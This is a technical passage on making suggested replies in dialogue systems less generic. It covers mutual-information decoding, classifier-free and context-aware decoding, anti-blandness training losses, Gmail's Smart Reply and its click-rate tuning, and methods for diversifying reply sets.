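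A more serious objection is that a reply can earn a high reverse score, P(x|y), without adding anything, because repeating the words of a message makes that message easy to guess. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train DialoGPT to maximise this score directly, the model learned to repeat the message back.

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, showed that reordering alone can cause a milder version of this problem. In their example, someone asks "What have you done with him in the bar last night?" An ordinary network answered "Nothing at all", but the top reply after reordering was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night", which says the same thing less naturally.

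On a collection of everyday dialogues, the overlap between each reply and the last message was 15.6% for the ordinary network, 31.5% with the reverse model and 26.7% with the anti-language model. Both models raised the overlap, as one might expect, since the two procedures approximate the same rule. The reverse model also increased the number of distinct word pairs by about half, an improvement by that automatic measure. Twenty graduate students then chatted with each system and rated how much specific information it gave on a scale from 1 to 5. The ordinary network scored 3.05, the reverse model 3.02 and the anti-language model 3.10.

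These ratings are hard to reconcile with DialoGPT's, but the networks were very different. Zhou and colleagues trained a small one on 13,000 dialogues, so its lists may have contained few good replies, and an echo could then easily rank first. They were also proposing a rival method, which changes the training. Rescoring made hardly any difference in the Douban experiment by Wu and colleagues either. Reordering by mutual information seems to help select the better replies from a strong generator, but to do little for a weak one.

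### The same subtraction in large language models

One large language model can compute both terms of the rule, so a second network isn't needed. Running the model with the message gives log P(y|x), and running it again without the message gives log P(y). Since 2023, several decoding methods have used this approach, usually word by word and for purposes other than avoiding dull replies.

In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), Sanchez and colleagues adapted a technique from image generation to make text follow its prompt more closely. For each possible next word w, the score is

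log P(w) + γ [log P(w|x) − log P(w)]

where x is the prompt and both probabilities also depend on the words written so far. With γ at 1 this is ordinary generation. Dividing the score by γ doesn't change which word comes top, and it turns the formula into log P(w|x) − λ log P(w), with λ = 1 − 1/γ. A γ of 1.5 corresponds to a λ of one third.

Shi and colleagues introduced context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) for models that answer questions from a document but tend to repeat facts they memorised in training. The method runs the model with and without the document, divides each word's probability with the document by its probability without it, raises that ratio to a power α, and multiplies the result by the probability with the document. Shi and colleagues describe this as an adjustment by pointwise mutual information, and the equivalent λ is α/(1 + α). *Temporal Guidance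 for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar rule from mutual information, citing Li and colleagues, but contrasts predictions from the whole text with predictions that lack the most recent part.

Scoring by mutual information can still select a garbled sentence, and the usual remedy is now to set a minimum probability. The method in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds such a threshold to classifier-free guidance, so the program never picks a word that has a very low probability given the prompt, however favourable the ratio. In the landlord example, requiring P(y|x) to be at least 0.001 would remove the garbled sentence, and any λ above 0.25 would then give the useful answer.

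Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, address dull text by running the model once on an empty input, storing the score it gives every word, and subtracting a multiple of those scores at each later step. Storing the scores adds about 1% to the running time, against roughly 50% for a method that runs a second model, but the stored scores don't depend on the words already written. Ding and colleagues also penalise words that the text has used recently. The best strength depended on the task, and converting their settings to λ shows how much the useful range shifts.

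| Task | Recommended α | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an encyclopedia passage | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Trivia questions | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| School mathematics, most settings | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.17 |

These settings are for particular models, and for Llama models Ding and colleagues recommend an α of about 0.1 even for open-ended text.

With nucleus sampling on the encyclopedia passages, the full method raised a score for resemblance to human text from 2.8 to 14.7 out of 100. When Ding and colleagues tested the two parts separately, subtracting the stored scores lowered the result from 2.8 to 1.8, while the penalty on repeated words raised it to 24.1, so the gain in variety came from the penalty. The subtraction may reduce variety because the formula multiplies the model's own scores by 1 + α, which concentrates probability on fewer words. The subtraction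 alone also cut the share of trivia questions answered correctly from 49.8% to 44.9%, though it raised accuracy in school mathematics slightly, from 73.9% to 74.7%. Both accuracies were highest with the two parts together.

Context-aware decoding has a clearer record of success, but it can also lower scores. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested it on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. When a passage contradicted what the model had memorised, the method raised scores by 7.8 points over ordinary sampling. When the passage agreed with the model's memory, it lowered scores by 2.1 points and got wrong 7.1% of the questions that sampling had got right. These figures are for an α of 1, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. At an α of 2, the loss on passages that agreed with the model's memory grew to 7.7 points.

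Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by making two comparisons. One replaces the passage with an unrelated one, and the other replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. With the strength of each comparison set separately, scores rose by 7.2 points on the contradictory passages and by 0.8 on the ordinary ones. Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses the model's ordinary prediction when the context barely changes it and the model is confident. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, that method averaged about the same as plain sampling, so using the ordinary prediction in those cases removed most of the benefit.

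None of these experiments involved suggesting replies to email. *From Awareness to Adherence* (2026) comes closest, adapting context-aware decoding to spoken conversation. Its method hides only the most informative part of the history from the comparison run, so the subtraction emphasises only that part.

Scoring email replies by mutual information can cause a loss much like the one on ordinary passages. It penalizes replies the model would be likely to give whatever the message, which helps when the default reply is wrong but can hurt when it is right. If a landlord writes only to confirm that the plumber has come, "Thanks!" is the best reply, but mutual information lowers its score because it is common.

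## Training against bland replies, and why Gmail put frequency back

Scoring by mutual information corrects the network's ranking of replies without changing the network itself. Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers instead changed the training to try to stop the network from favouring stock replies. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested a penalty on Douban. Google had the opposite problem in 2017, when its new reply model for Gmail made suggestions that were too specific, and its engineers had to make the system favour common replies again.

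### Making common words and replies count for less

In ordinary likelihood training, the loss for each word is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the word the person wrote. Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018), in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, multiplied each word's loss by 1/f^0.4, where f is the number of times the word occurs in the training data. In their film subtitle data, "it" occurs 383,979 times and has a weight of 0.0058, while "cupboard" occurs 186 times and has a weight of 0.124. A poor prediction of "cupboard" adds 21 times as much to the loss as an equally poor prediction of "it".

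The share of distinct words in the network's subtitle replies rose from 1.43% to 7.56%, close to the 8.68% in human replies. Word overlap with the human replies barely fell, from 13.3 to 12.9. On English Twitter, variety rose about as much, but overlap fell from 10.6 to 7.5.

Nakamura and colleagues argued that the weights change only how fast the network learns rare words, not the distribution it converges to. That can't be right for a network trained to its optimum. The weighted loss is lowest when each word's probability is proportional to its true probability times its weight, so the network's log-probability is the true one minus 0.4 log f, plus a constant. This is the mutual-information rule applied word by word, with λ at 0.4 and plain word counts in place of a language model. If "it" had a true probability of 0.5 at some point in a sentence and "cupboard" 0.05, the weighted network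 would make "cupboard" about twice as probable as "it". At most points in a sentence, grammar leaves few plausible words, which may be why Nakamura and colleagues saw no serious grammatical problems with exponents below 0.7.

*Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019) uses similar weights but can also base them on word counts from the network's own output, so that they adjust to the words the network is currently overusing.

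In *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018) trained on seven million pairs of posts and replies from Chinese social media, giving each whole reply a weight between 0 and 1. The weight was lower if many people had sent the same reply, or if the reply was much shorter or longer than average. For a post saying it's pretty good to be single, the reply "I think so", which occurred 30 times, had a weight of 0.15, while a ten-token reply about 23 lonely years, which occurred once, had a weight of 1.

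Three annotators then rated replies to 500 new posts. The share they found acceptable rose from 42% to 55%, and the share they found both interesting and relevant rose from 10.6% to 18.1%. The frequency weight alone left acceptance at 42%, while the length weight alone raised it to 51%. Liu and colleagues had counted only exact repeats, and only about 0.5% of the replies occurred more than three times. Most repetition in people's replies is the same meaning in different words, which a count of identical sentences misses.

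They also tried reordering replies with a reverse model, but this made the replies blander. On 100,000 further posts, the ordinary network answered "I want to know, too" 3,211 times, the reordered system 13,764 times and the weighted network 738 times.

### Deleting generic pairs

Filtering goes further than weighting, since it removes some pairs from the training data altogether. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, measured how many different messages each reply follows, using the entropy

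H(y) = −Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

where p(x|y) is the share of the reply's occurrences that follow message x. A reply that only ever follows one message has an entropy of 0, and one that follows eight messages equally often has an entropy of 3. "I don't know" scores high. Deleting every pair whose reply scored above 1 removed 7% of a collection of everyday dialogues, and the network trained on the rest beat the unfiltered one on 16 of 17 automatic measures.

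Csaky and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. The gains were smaller on film scripts and Twitter. On Twitter, random replies from the training data scored higher than the networks' replies on some measures, so it is hard to tell how much an improvement on those measures means. Filtering also has a drawback that none of the 17 measures would show. A network that rarely sees "I don't know" in training will rarely produce it, even when the person being asked doesn't know.

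### Penalising the network's own output

Weighting and filtering act on what people wrote, but two methods from 2019 have the network write replies during training and penalise what it overuses.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, started from a network that had already trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples. They kept a running count of the words it generated and compared each word's share with its share in human text. For every overused word they added a term to the loss:

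−β log(1 − p), with β = q log(q/h)

Here p is the probability the network gave the word, q is the word's share of the network's output and h is its share of human text. The extra term is small when p is near 0 and grows quickly as p approaches 1. If a word makes up 4% of the network's output and 2% of human text, β is about 0.028. β falls to zero as the two shares converge, which removes the penalty, whereas a fixed weight would keep penalizing the word.

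This penalty cut the overuse of the most common words by nine percentage points, down to the human rate, though the network predicted unseen text slightly less well. Judges asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time preferred the penalised one by a statistically significant margin. But a network could match human word frequencies perfectly and still suggest "Thanks!" as every reply to the landlord, as long as it used the word less elsewhere, so matching them is a modest goal for reply suggestion.

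He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, penalized whole replies that the network produced too often. During training, their program generated a reply to each message and calculated what share of the network's replies over the last 200 batches of examples were identical to it. If the share exceeded a threshold, one update lowered the probability of that reply and another raised the probability of a human-written one. They measured the result by the most frequent reply's share of each system's output, which the table gives for their strictest threshold.

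| Source of dialogues | Human replies | Ordinary network | Mutual-information decoding | Negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support chats | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Telephone conversations | 10.0% | 37.4% | 23% | 9.8% |
| Film subtitles | 0.47% | 20% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

At first, the training made the network produce long, rambling sentences. Every penalised reply ends with the marker that makes the program stop writing, so the network learned to avoid that marker. Removing the penalty from the marker entirely made the replies extremely short, so He and Glass settled on a tenth of the full penalty. A strict threshold could still make replies too long or ungrammatical. Judges who compared the old and new replies side by side called a tie more than half the time on two of the three datasets. When they had a preference, they usually chose the new reply, most clearly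 on the telephone conversations (36.4% to 18.3%).

Some of the new replies were varied but irrelevant. When a speaker described some dogs as long-haired, the ordinary network answered "I don't know" and the retrained one answered "I've been in a very very good shape". He and Glass also reported that settings for mutual-information decoding did not carry over from one dataset to another, as one would expect if the useful range of λ is narrow and varies by message.

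### Training for mutual information

Two other methods put something close to mutual information into the training objective. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, trained a reply network together with a reverse model. The reply network received a higher reward when the reverse model assigned the true message a high probability. The average log of that probability is a lower bound on the mutual information between messages and replies, so raising it pushes the mutual information up. A third network learned to tell generated replies from human ones, and the reply network was also trained to reduce the difference between them, which encouraged replies as varied as people's.

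Crowd workers compared replies to 600 Reddit messages. They found the most elaborate version more informative than ordinary reordering by a reverse model in 51.6% of comparisons, and more relevant in 49.7%. Training it took about 3.5 times as much computation as training the plain network. They still found human replies more informative in 61.5% of comparisons, so the extra computation closed very little of the gap.

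Zhou and colleagues, who had shown that reordering makes replies echo the message, proposed what they call inverse adversarial training. Their program damages the conversation so far by shuffling, dropping or replacing sentences and words. It then computes a reward for each reply:

R = log P(y|x) − log P(y|x′)

where x is the real conversation and x′ the damaged one. "Thanks!" is about as probable after a scrambled conversation as after the real one, so it earns almost nothing. The reward is pointwise mutual information with a scrambled conversation standing in for no conversation at all. A separate penalty applies when the network gives a reply nearly the same probability in both cases.

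In the test with 20 graduate students, the retrained network scored 3.34 out of 5 for specific information and 3.05 for consistency with the conversation, against 3.05 and 2.69 for the ordinary network. Its replies overlapped with the last message no more than the ordinary network's did (15.4% against 15.6%). This was a better result than either form of rescoring achieved on the same dialogues, though the test was the inventors' own.

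Later training methods combined some of these penalties with other losses. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022), for example, adds the frequency-aware loss to ordinary likelihood training, along with other terms. Negative training also resembles the preference training behind today's assistants, which lowers the probability of outputs the network has produced, but judges rather than a count determine which outputs to penalize. None of the experiments above involved replies for people to send under their own names, and the right amount of blandness for those replies turns out to be different.

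### Picking the true reply out of a batch

*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes the matching model that Strope and Kurzweil announced for Gmail. The model, which has no LSTM, looks up a stored vector for every word and short run of words in an email, adds these vectors together and passes the sum through three layers of a neural network to get one vector for the message. A parallel network does the same for each reply. The score S(x, y) is the dot product of the two vectors.

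The engineers wanted the score to yield P(y|x), but turning scores into probabilities means adding up over every possible reply, which is far too slow to do at each training step. They used a shortcut. The program takes a batch of, say, 50 emails along with the 50 replies that people sent to them. For each email, the network has to pick out the true reply from all 50, and the other 49, which belong to other people's emails, serve as wrong answers, or negatives. The probability it gives to reply y is

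e^S(x, y) / [e^S(x, y₁) + e^S(x, y₂) + … + e^S(x, y₅₀)]

and training raises this probability for the true reply. One matrix multiplication produces all 2,500 scores, so the negatives cost almost nothing. More of them helped. When the test was to find the true reply among 100, a model trained with batches of 25 succeeded 48% of the time and one trained with batches of 50 succeeded 52% of the time.

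The shortcut changes what the network learns. Consider one email x and its K candidate replies. The true reply comes from P(y|x), and each of the others follows the prior P(y), because it answers some unrelated email. Someone who knew all these probabilities and saw the candidates in random order would judge the chance that candidate k is the true one to be proportional to

P(yₖ|x) × [the product of P(yⱼ) over all the other candidates]

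Dividing the first factor by P(yₖ) and multiplying the second by it leaves the value unchanged:

[P(yₖ|x) / P(yₖ)] × [the product of P(yⱼ) over all K candidates]

The second bracket is now the same for every candidate, so it cancels. The best possible guess gives each candidate a probability proportional to the ratio of P(y|x) to P(y). The network's probabilities are proportional to e^S, so they match the best guess when

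S(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the email. It adds the same amount to every reply's score, so it never affects which reply comes first.

Suppose the batch for the landlord's email contains only two replies, "Thanks!" and "Yes, I'll be in". "Thanks!" is more than eight times as probable after this email, but it also appears as a wrong answer 5,000 times as often, so a perfect network would put 99.8% on "Yes, I'll be in". The training subtracts the prior even though it has no explicit step for doing so.

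Ma and Collins (2018) proved the general result, for any number of negatives, in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) states it in one line, as pointwise mutual information plus a function of x. Researchers had already found a similar relationship in word2vec, a method for turning words into vectors.

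Ma and Collins's work may also explain another of Google's findings. Henderson and colleagues found that training the network to pick the right reply from a batch gave 20% fewer errors than training it to label each pair separately as right or wrong. The proof for separate labelling needs a stronger assumption because the network must also get the message-only term right. That term cancels when the network picks from a batch.

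### What happened in Gmail

The engineers tested successive versions on live users of Inbox and compared each one's click rate and latency, the time taken to produce suggestions, with those of the 2016 LSTM system.

| Version | Click rate, relative to the 2016 system | Latency, relative to the 2016 system |
|---|---|---|
| Matching model, then a slower model to rescore its best candidates | 67% | 10% |
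| The same, with a bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| The same, with better sampling of training data and extra features | 104% | 10% |
| Matching model alone, with more negatives and extra features | 104% | 2% |
| The same, with a faster search | 104% | 1% |

The model in the top row tended to suggest replies that were too specific and often too long. Henderson and colleagues traced this to the negatives: common replies turn up more often as wrong answers, so the network marks them down. They corrected it with a language model that estimates how common each reply is:

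final score = S(x, y) + α log P(y)

They chose α by online experiment. The extra term depends only on the reply, so the program can compute it in advance for the whole response set.

This one change raised the click rate from 67% to 88% of the old system's, a gain of nearly a third. The rise from 88% to 104% combined two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. One of them used details beyond the body of the email, such as the subject line, with a small network for each feature and another to combine them. Henderson and colleagues give no margins of error or absolute click rates, but a 21-point jump from a single added term is hard to attribute to chance.

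Their example is an email that asks "Did you manage to print the document?"

| With the bonus for common replies | Without it |
|---|---|
| Yes, I did. | It's printed. |
| Yes, it's done. | I have printed it. |
| No, I didn't. | Yes, all done. |

The replies on the right are acceptable, but they sound slightly stiff and repeat the subject of the email, as replies chosen by mutual information often do. All three also mean yes, so a user who had forgotten to print the document would have no suitable reply to tap.

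Skype's engineers made a similar correction. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes a matching model that adds α times a language-model score to suppress very specific replies. The engineers also used frequency to build Skype's response set, taking the 100,000 most frequent replies and keeping the 30,000 with the best language-model scores.

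### One setting, reached from opposite ends

Substituting the ideal score into Gmail's formula gives

log P(y|x) − log P(y) + c(x) + α log P(y) = log P(y|x) − (1 − α) log P(y) + c(x)

This is the mutual-information rule with λ = 1 − α. When α is 0, the system ranks by the full ratio, and when α is 1, it ranks by plain likelihood. Li and colleagues raised λ from 0 because their generator was bland, while Google lowered it from 1 in its 2017 system because the matching model was too specific. Lowering λ gave common replies a bonus, whereas Google's 2016 system had needed a light penalty on them.

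The table compares the landlord's email with the printing email. The probabilities for the printing email are again invented. They are 0.04 for "Yes, I did", with a prior of 0.001, and 0.004 for "It's printed", with a prior of 0.000002. The higher score for each email is in bold.

| Email | Reply | α = 0 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber on Thursday | "Thanks!" | 0.18 | −1.91 | **−2.81** |
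| Plumber on Thursday | "Yes, I'll be in" | **6.55** | **−1.51** | −4.96 |
| Printing | "Yes, I did" | 3.69 | **−1.15** | **−3.22** |
| Printing | "It's printed" | **7.60** | −1.58 | −5.52 |

With α at 0, the system suggests the stiff reply about printing, and with α at 1 it suggests a reply that thanks the landlord without answering the question. Any value between about 0.63 and 0.75 produces the natural reply to both emails.

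The identity rests on several assumptions, and Gmail's system meets them only roughly:

- **The negatives follow the prior.** Random batches ensure this, but the prior is then the frequency of replies in the training sample. When Google changed how it sampled the data, it may have changed the prior that the network subtracts.
- **The network can represent the ideal score and has trained long enough to find it.** Each email and each reply is reduced to 500 numbers, which cannot capture every ratio exactly. Rare replies give the network little to learn from, so their scores are probably the least reliable.
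- **The language model estimates the same prior.** Gmail's language model is separate from the matching network, so its errors don't cancel the network's errors. The sum α log P(y) − log P(y) is only exactly (α − 1) log P(y) if both terms refer to the same P(y).

Skype's system differs even more because its training loss for each pair compares the true reply with other replies and the true message with other messages in one denominator. The derivation above therefore does not apply directly. Common replies still often appear as wrong answers, which is presumably why Skype needed a correction too.

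The message-only term c(x) doesn't affect the ranking of replies to one email, but it limits other uses of the score. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that this kind of training recovers the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant, so the scores don't directly give the mutual information. For the same reason, comparing scores across two emails doesn't show which one has the better suggestion.

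The choice of negatives can also set the balance. Word2vec draws its negatives in proportion to word frequency raised to the power of ¾. If a reply model did the same, the ideal score would subtract only three quarters of log P(y), which is the same as setting α to 0.25. The advantage of a separate α is that engineers can adjust it while the system is running, without retraining the network.

### What a click measures

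Google used click rate to set the balance. Henderson and colleagues define click rate as the percentage of times users click on a suggestion when the system shows some, and they treat it as an approximation of how useful the suggestions are. It has a clear advantage over the tests Kannan and colleagues ran on past emails, because users choose among real suggestions for their own mail, and a good suggestion counts even if the user would have worded it differently.

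But judging replies by click rate favors safe ones. Users click a reply when it is true, polite enough and close enough to what they meant to say, and every added detail is another chance to get one of these wrong. Almost anyone who printed the document could send "Yes, I did," but only those who also left it on the desk could send "Yes, it's on your desk." Henderson and colleagues say that without the bonus, the model ranked closely related replies above generic ones that users were more likely to choose. Outlook's users also tend to prefer short, positive replies.

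All clicks count equally, however much typing they save. Suppose that "Yes, I did" gets 10 clicks per 100 displays and saves two seconds per click, while "Yes, it's on your desk" gets 5 clicks and saves six seconds per click. The short reply gets more clicks, but the longer one saves 30 seconds per 100 displays, compared with 20 for the short one. A click also counts the same whether the user sends the reply unchanged, rewrites half of it or deletes it and starts again.

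The click rate also depends on when suggestions appear. A stricter triggering model that showed suggestions only for the easiest emails would probably raise the rate while helping fewer people. The share of all mobile replies that Smart Reply assisted avoids this problem because its denominator includes replies to emails for which the system made no suggestions. However, it still counts a one-word "Thanks" the same as a full answer.

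Users therefore want some of the blandness, and some comes from tuning for clicks, but click rates alone cannot separate the two. If Google had tuned α to maximise time saved, it might well have chosen a lower value and shown longer, more specific replies that fewer people tapped.

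## Offering suggestions that differ in meaning

The bonus for common replies made each of Gmail's suggestions easier to use, but users see several suggestions at once, usually three, and tap at most one. Replies that are good individually can still make a bad set if they all mean the same thing. Deb and colleagues, the Skype engineers, give the example of a system that answers "Want to meet up for lunch?" with "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok". All three fit the message, but someone who is busy at lunchtime can't use any of them. "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" would suit more people.

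### Why the top three replies agree

A program that scores replies one at a time tends to produce repetitive sets, because replies that mean the same thing, such as different wordings of "yes", get similar scores. Matching models are especially prone to this. Their training gives similar vectors to replies that people send in similar situations, so the replies closest to a message are also close to one another. Before any clean-up, Skype's top five answers to "I'm betting on snow tomorrow" were "I hope so" and "I hope so too" with different punctuation. Deb and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned its task well. Its training data pair each message with the one reply that someone sent, so it is never trained on several different answers to the same message.

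A better aim is to maximise the chance that at least one suggestion is useful. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 70% of the landlord's tenants want to say that someone will be home, 12% want to say that nobody will, and 8% want to ask what time the plumber is coming. Three wordings of "someone will be home" serve 70% of tenants, while one reply for each meaning serves 90%.

This assumes that tenants will tap any wording of what they mean. If they accept a given wording only 60% of the time, one "yes" serves 42% of all tenants. A second wording of "yes" serves another 17%, because many tenants meant yes but disliked the first wording. A refusal serves only 7%. The best set then has two acceptances and a refusal, so some repetition can be useful.

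### Sorting replies by intent

To avoid repetition, a program needs to know which replies mean the same thing. Kannan and colleagues worked this out in advance for Smart Reply's whole response set. A parser, which analyses the grammar of a sentence, first reduced each common reply to a core form by dropping modifiers, which makes "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" look much the same.

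The engineers next picked about 100 intents by hand, such as thanking someone, and gave each one three to five example replies. To spread these intent labels over a few million sentences, they built a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Every reply is a point, and so is every run of up to three words. A link joins each reply to the runs it contains, so "Thanks for letting me know" connects to "Thanks!" through the word "thanks". The graph can also link a message to its reply, such as "When should we meet?" to "How about Friday?"

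The software gives each reply i a list Ĉᵢ of probabilities, one for each intent, and looks for the lists that make this sum as small as possible:

sᵢ‖Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ‖² + μ₁‖Ĉᵢ − U‖² + μ₂ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ‖Ĉᵢ − Ĉⱼ‖²

The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of squared differences between two lists. In the first term, Cᵢ is the label a person gave the reply, and sᵢ is 1 if that label exists and 0 if not, so this term keeps hand-labelled examples close to their labels. U spreads probability evenly over all intents, so the second term stops weak evidence from producing a confident label. The third term pulls each reply's label towards those of the points j that link to it, more strongly where the weight wᵢⱼ is larger. μ₁ and μ₂ set the balance between the terms.

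If the neighbours' lists stay fixed, the best list for a reply is a weighted average of its hand label (if any), the even spread and its neighbours' lists. Labels therefore spread from the examples one link at a time. After five rounds, the engineers held the results fixed, drew 100 random replies that still had no intent, and treated each as the possible start of a new intent. They repeated this until no new intents appeared, ending with up to five times as many as they started with. Finally, human raters judged whether the strongest members of each group belonged there.

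Each reply has exactly one intent, and Smart Reply never shows two replies with the same intent. But whether two replies mean the same thing can depend on the message. Smart Reply suggested both "Sure, I'll be there" and "Yes, I can" for the question about tomorrow's meeting, so they must have had different intents. That distinction makes sense in general, but the two replies mean the same thing as answers to that question.

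Another rule guarantees a choice between yes and no. If at least one of the top two suggestions is clearly affirmative (for example, it starts with "Yes" or "Sure") and none of the top three is negative, a refusal replaces the third. When the top suggestions are all refusals, a matching rule inserts an acceptance.

Each day the system produced 12,900 different suggestions covering 376 intents. Users chose 4,115 of the suggestions and 313 of the intents at least once, so a handful of canned replies would not have been enough. Of the suggestions they used, 45% were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third. Because the third position usually holds the reply that differs, Kannan and colleagues take the 20% as evidence that diversity is crucial. That evidence is weak, since any third suggestion would probably get some clicks.

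Kannan and colleagues' better evidence comes from a test that switched off the diversity component and showed the three highest-scoring replies. The click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, for example from 10 clicks per 100 displays to 9.25. The loss was real but modest, and much smaller than the gain from Gmail's bonus for common replies. The test removed both rules together, so we can't tell whether the forced refusals raised or lowered the click rate. Kannan and colleagues justified the refusals instead as a way to give users a real choice.

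According to Henderson and colleagues, Gmail's 2017 system kept a separate diversity step, which chose the final three replies from roughly the 100 best found by the matching model. Google's messaging app Allo chose the meaning first, as Khaitan (2016) explained in *Chat Smarter with Allo*. One network predicted a class of meaning from the conversation, and another picked a wording from that class, such as "I'm at work" in reply to "Where are you?". Choosing the meaning first should also reduce the advantage of stock phrases, because the probability of a class includes all of its wordings.

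### Penalising similarity

Skype's engineers had no intent labels because privacy rules kept them from reading the messages. They began by merging replies that differed only in punctuation, contractions or synonyms such as "yeah" and "yes". They also merged replies that differed by one word, unless that word was a negation, so "I can" and "I cannot" stayed separate.

They then tried maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, a method from search engines that lowers the rank of results resembling the others. For each of the K best candidates, the program first computes its average similarity to the rest:

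Nₖ = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ cos(yₖ, yⱼ), summed over all j other than k

where cos is the cosine similarity of two reply vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It then ranks the candidates by

βSₖ − (1 − β)Nₖ

where Sₖ is the candidate's original score and β sets the balance.

Suppose that "Sure", "Ok" and "Sorry I can't" score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The two acceptances have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the refusal, so N is 0.6 for each acceptance and 0.3 for the refusal. With β at 0.8, the final scores are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.14, and the order stays the same. With β at 0.5, they are −0.10, −0.125 and −0.025, and the refusal moves from last place to first. The formula favors any reply that is unlike the others, even one that differs because it is wrong.

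Deb and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge suggestions for 2,000 messages. A defect is an incorrect suggestion, and a duplicate is a set in which at least two of the three suggestions have nearly the same meaning. The table also includes their own method, a latent-variable model.

| Method | Defects | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Matching model alone | 7.2% | 48.6% |
| Matching model with merging | 7.8% | 31.7% |
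| Matching model with merging and MMR | 12.0% | 19.4% |
| Latent-variable model with merging | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Latent-variable model with merging and MMR | 10.2% | 15.1% |

The MMR rows are for a β of 0.1. By the printed formula, a higher β should produce more duplicates, but in the results it produces fewer, so the β in the results is probably the weight on N. MMR removed duplicates from the matching model's sets but greatly increased defects, while the latent-variable model removed about as many duplicates with hardly any increase in defects.

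### Guessing the hidden intent

A latent variable is an unrecorded quantity that helps explain the data. In Skype's model it is a list of 256 numbers, z, meant to capture whatever decides between possible replies, such as whether the person is free for lunch. Training keeps the finished matching model unchanged and adds two small networks. The first takes the vectors of the message and the real reply and produces a range of plausible values for z. The second takes the message vector and a value drawn from that range, and is trained to reconstruct the reply vector. A penalty keeps the ranges close to a standard bell curve. Because the second network already has the message vector, z is most useful if it carries information about the reply that the message doesn't provide.

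When a new message arrives, the program has no reply to look at, so it draws 300 values of z from the bell curve. Each value gives a predicted reply vector, and the reply on the list that best fits that vector gets one vote. The replies with the most votes become the suggestions. If some values correspond to a person who is free and others to a person who is busy, acceptances and refusals should both get votes.

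Comparing all 300 predictions with all 30,000 replies on the list took 99 milliseconds, which was too slow. The engineers first used the matching model to pick 15 candidates, then allowed votes only for those. This cut the time to 10 milliseconds, about 1 millisecond more than the matching model needed alone. It also reduced defects, since an unusual value of z could no longer select an irrelevant reply, though it left slightly more duplicates.

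Overall, the method cut duplicates by 30–40%. In a two-week test on 10% of users, the click rate rose by 4.7%, and Skype then gave the model to everyone. Clicks rose by 10.3% on the second suggestion and 6.7% on the third, but by only 1.0% on the first, which could be chance. The two models usually agree on the first suggestion, so this pattern fits the explanation that variety caused the gain. The gain is similar in size to Google's 7.5% loss, but Skype's comparison system already merged near-identical wordings, so the 4.7% is in addition to any gain from merging. Deb and colleagues saw similar gains in Outlook.

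### Simulating the user

MMR needs someone to decide how much relevance to give up for variety. Towle and Zhou (2023), in *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply*, avoid that choice by scoring whole sets. Their system, SimSR, uses a matching model to find 15 candidate replies, and then uses the same model to guess 25 replies the user might want to send, with a probability for each. The value of a set Y is

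V(Y) = Σₘ p(yₘ|x) × [the highest similarity between yₘ and any reply in Y]

where the sum runs over the 25 simulated replies. This is close to minimum Bayes risk decoding, but for a set instead of a single reply. Once the set contains one good "yes", another adds little, because the simulated users who want to say yes already have a close match. Variety follows from the aim of serving at least one wish of each likely user, without a separate penalty.

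There are 455 ways to choose three replies from 15, so the program can check them all, though Towle and Zhou mostly used a shortcut that checks 114 sets. They tested SimSR on Reddit comments and on PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of chats between crowdworkers who each play a character. The best of its three suggestions had more word overlap with the real reply than any rival method's (2.40 against 2.17 on Reddit, and 7.71 against 6.66 on PERSONA-CHAT), and its sets were the least repetitive. Towle and Zhou also used the simulated users to score replies one by one and took the top three. On both collections, these sets were nearly three times as repetitive as the matching model's own, so most of the benefit came from judging the three replies together.

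When someone asked "So do you have any pets?", the matching model suggested three ways of saying no. SimSR suggested two, along with "Yes I have 2 dogs."

The method approximates similarity by counting shared words, so it treats "I will be there" and "I will not be there" as almost identical and "Sure" and "Okay" as unrelated. It also simulates the user with the same matching model that chose the candidates, so if the model underestimates how often people refuse, the simulation will too. Towle and Zhou note that they did not test the method on email.

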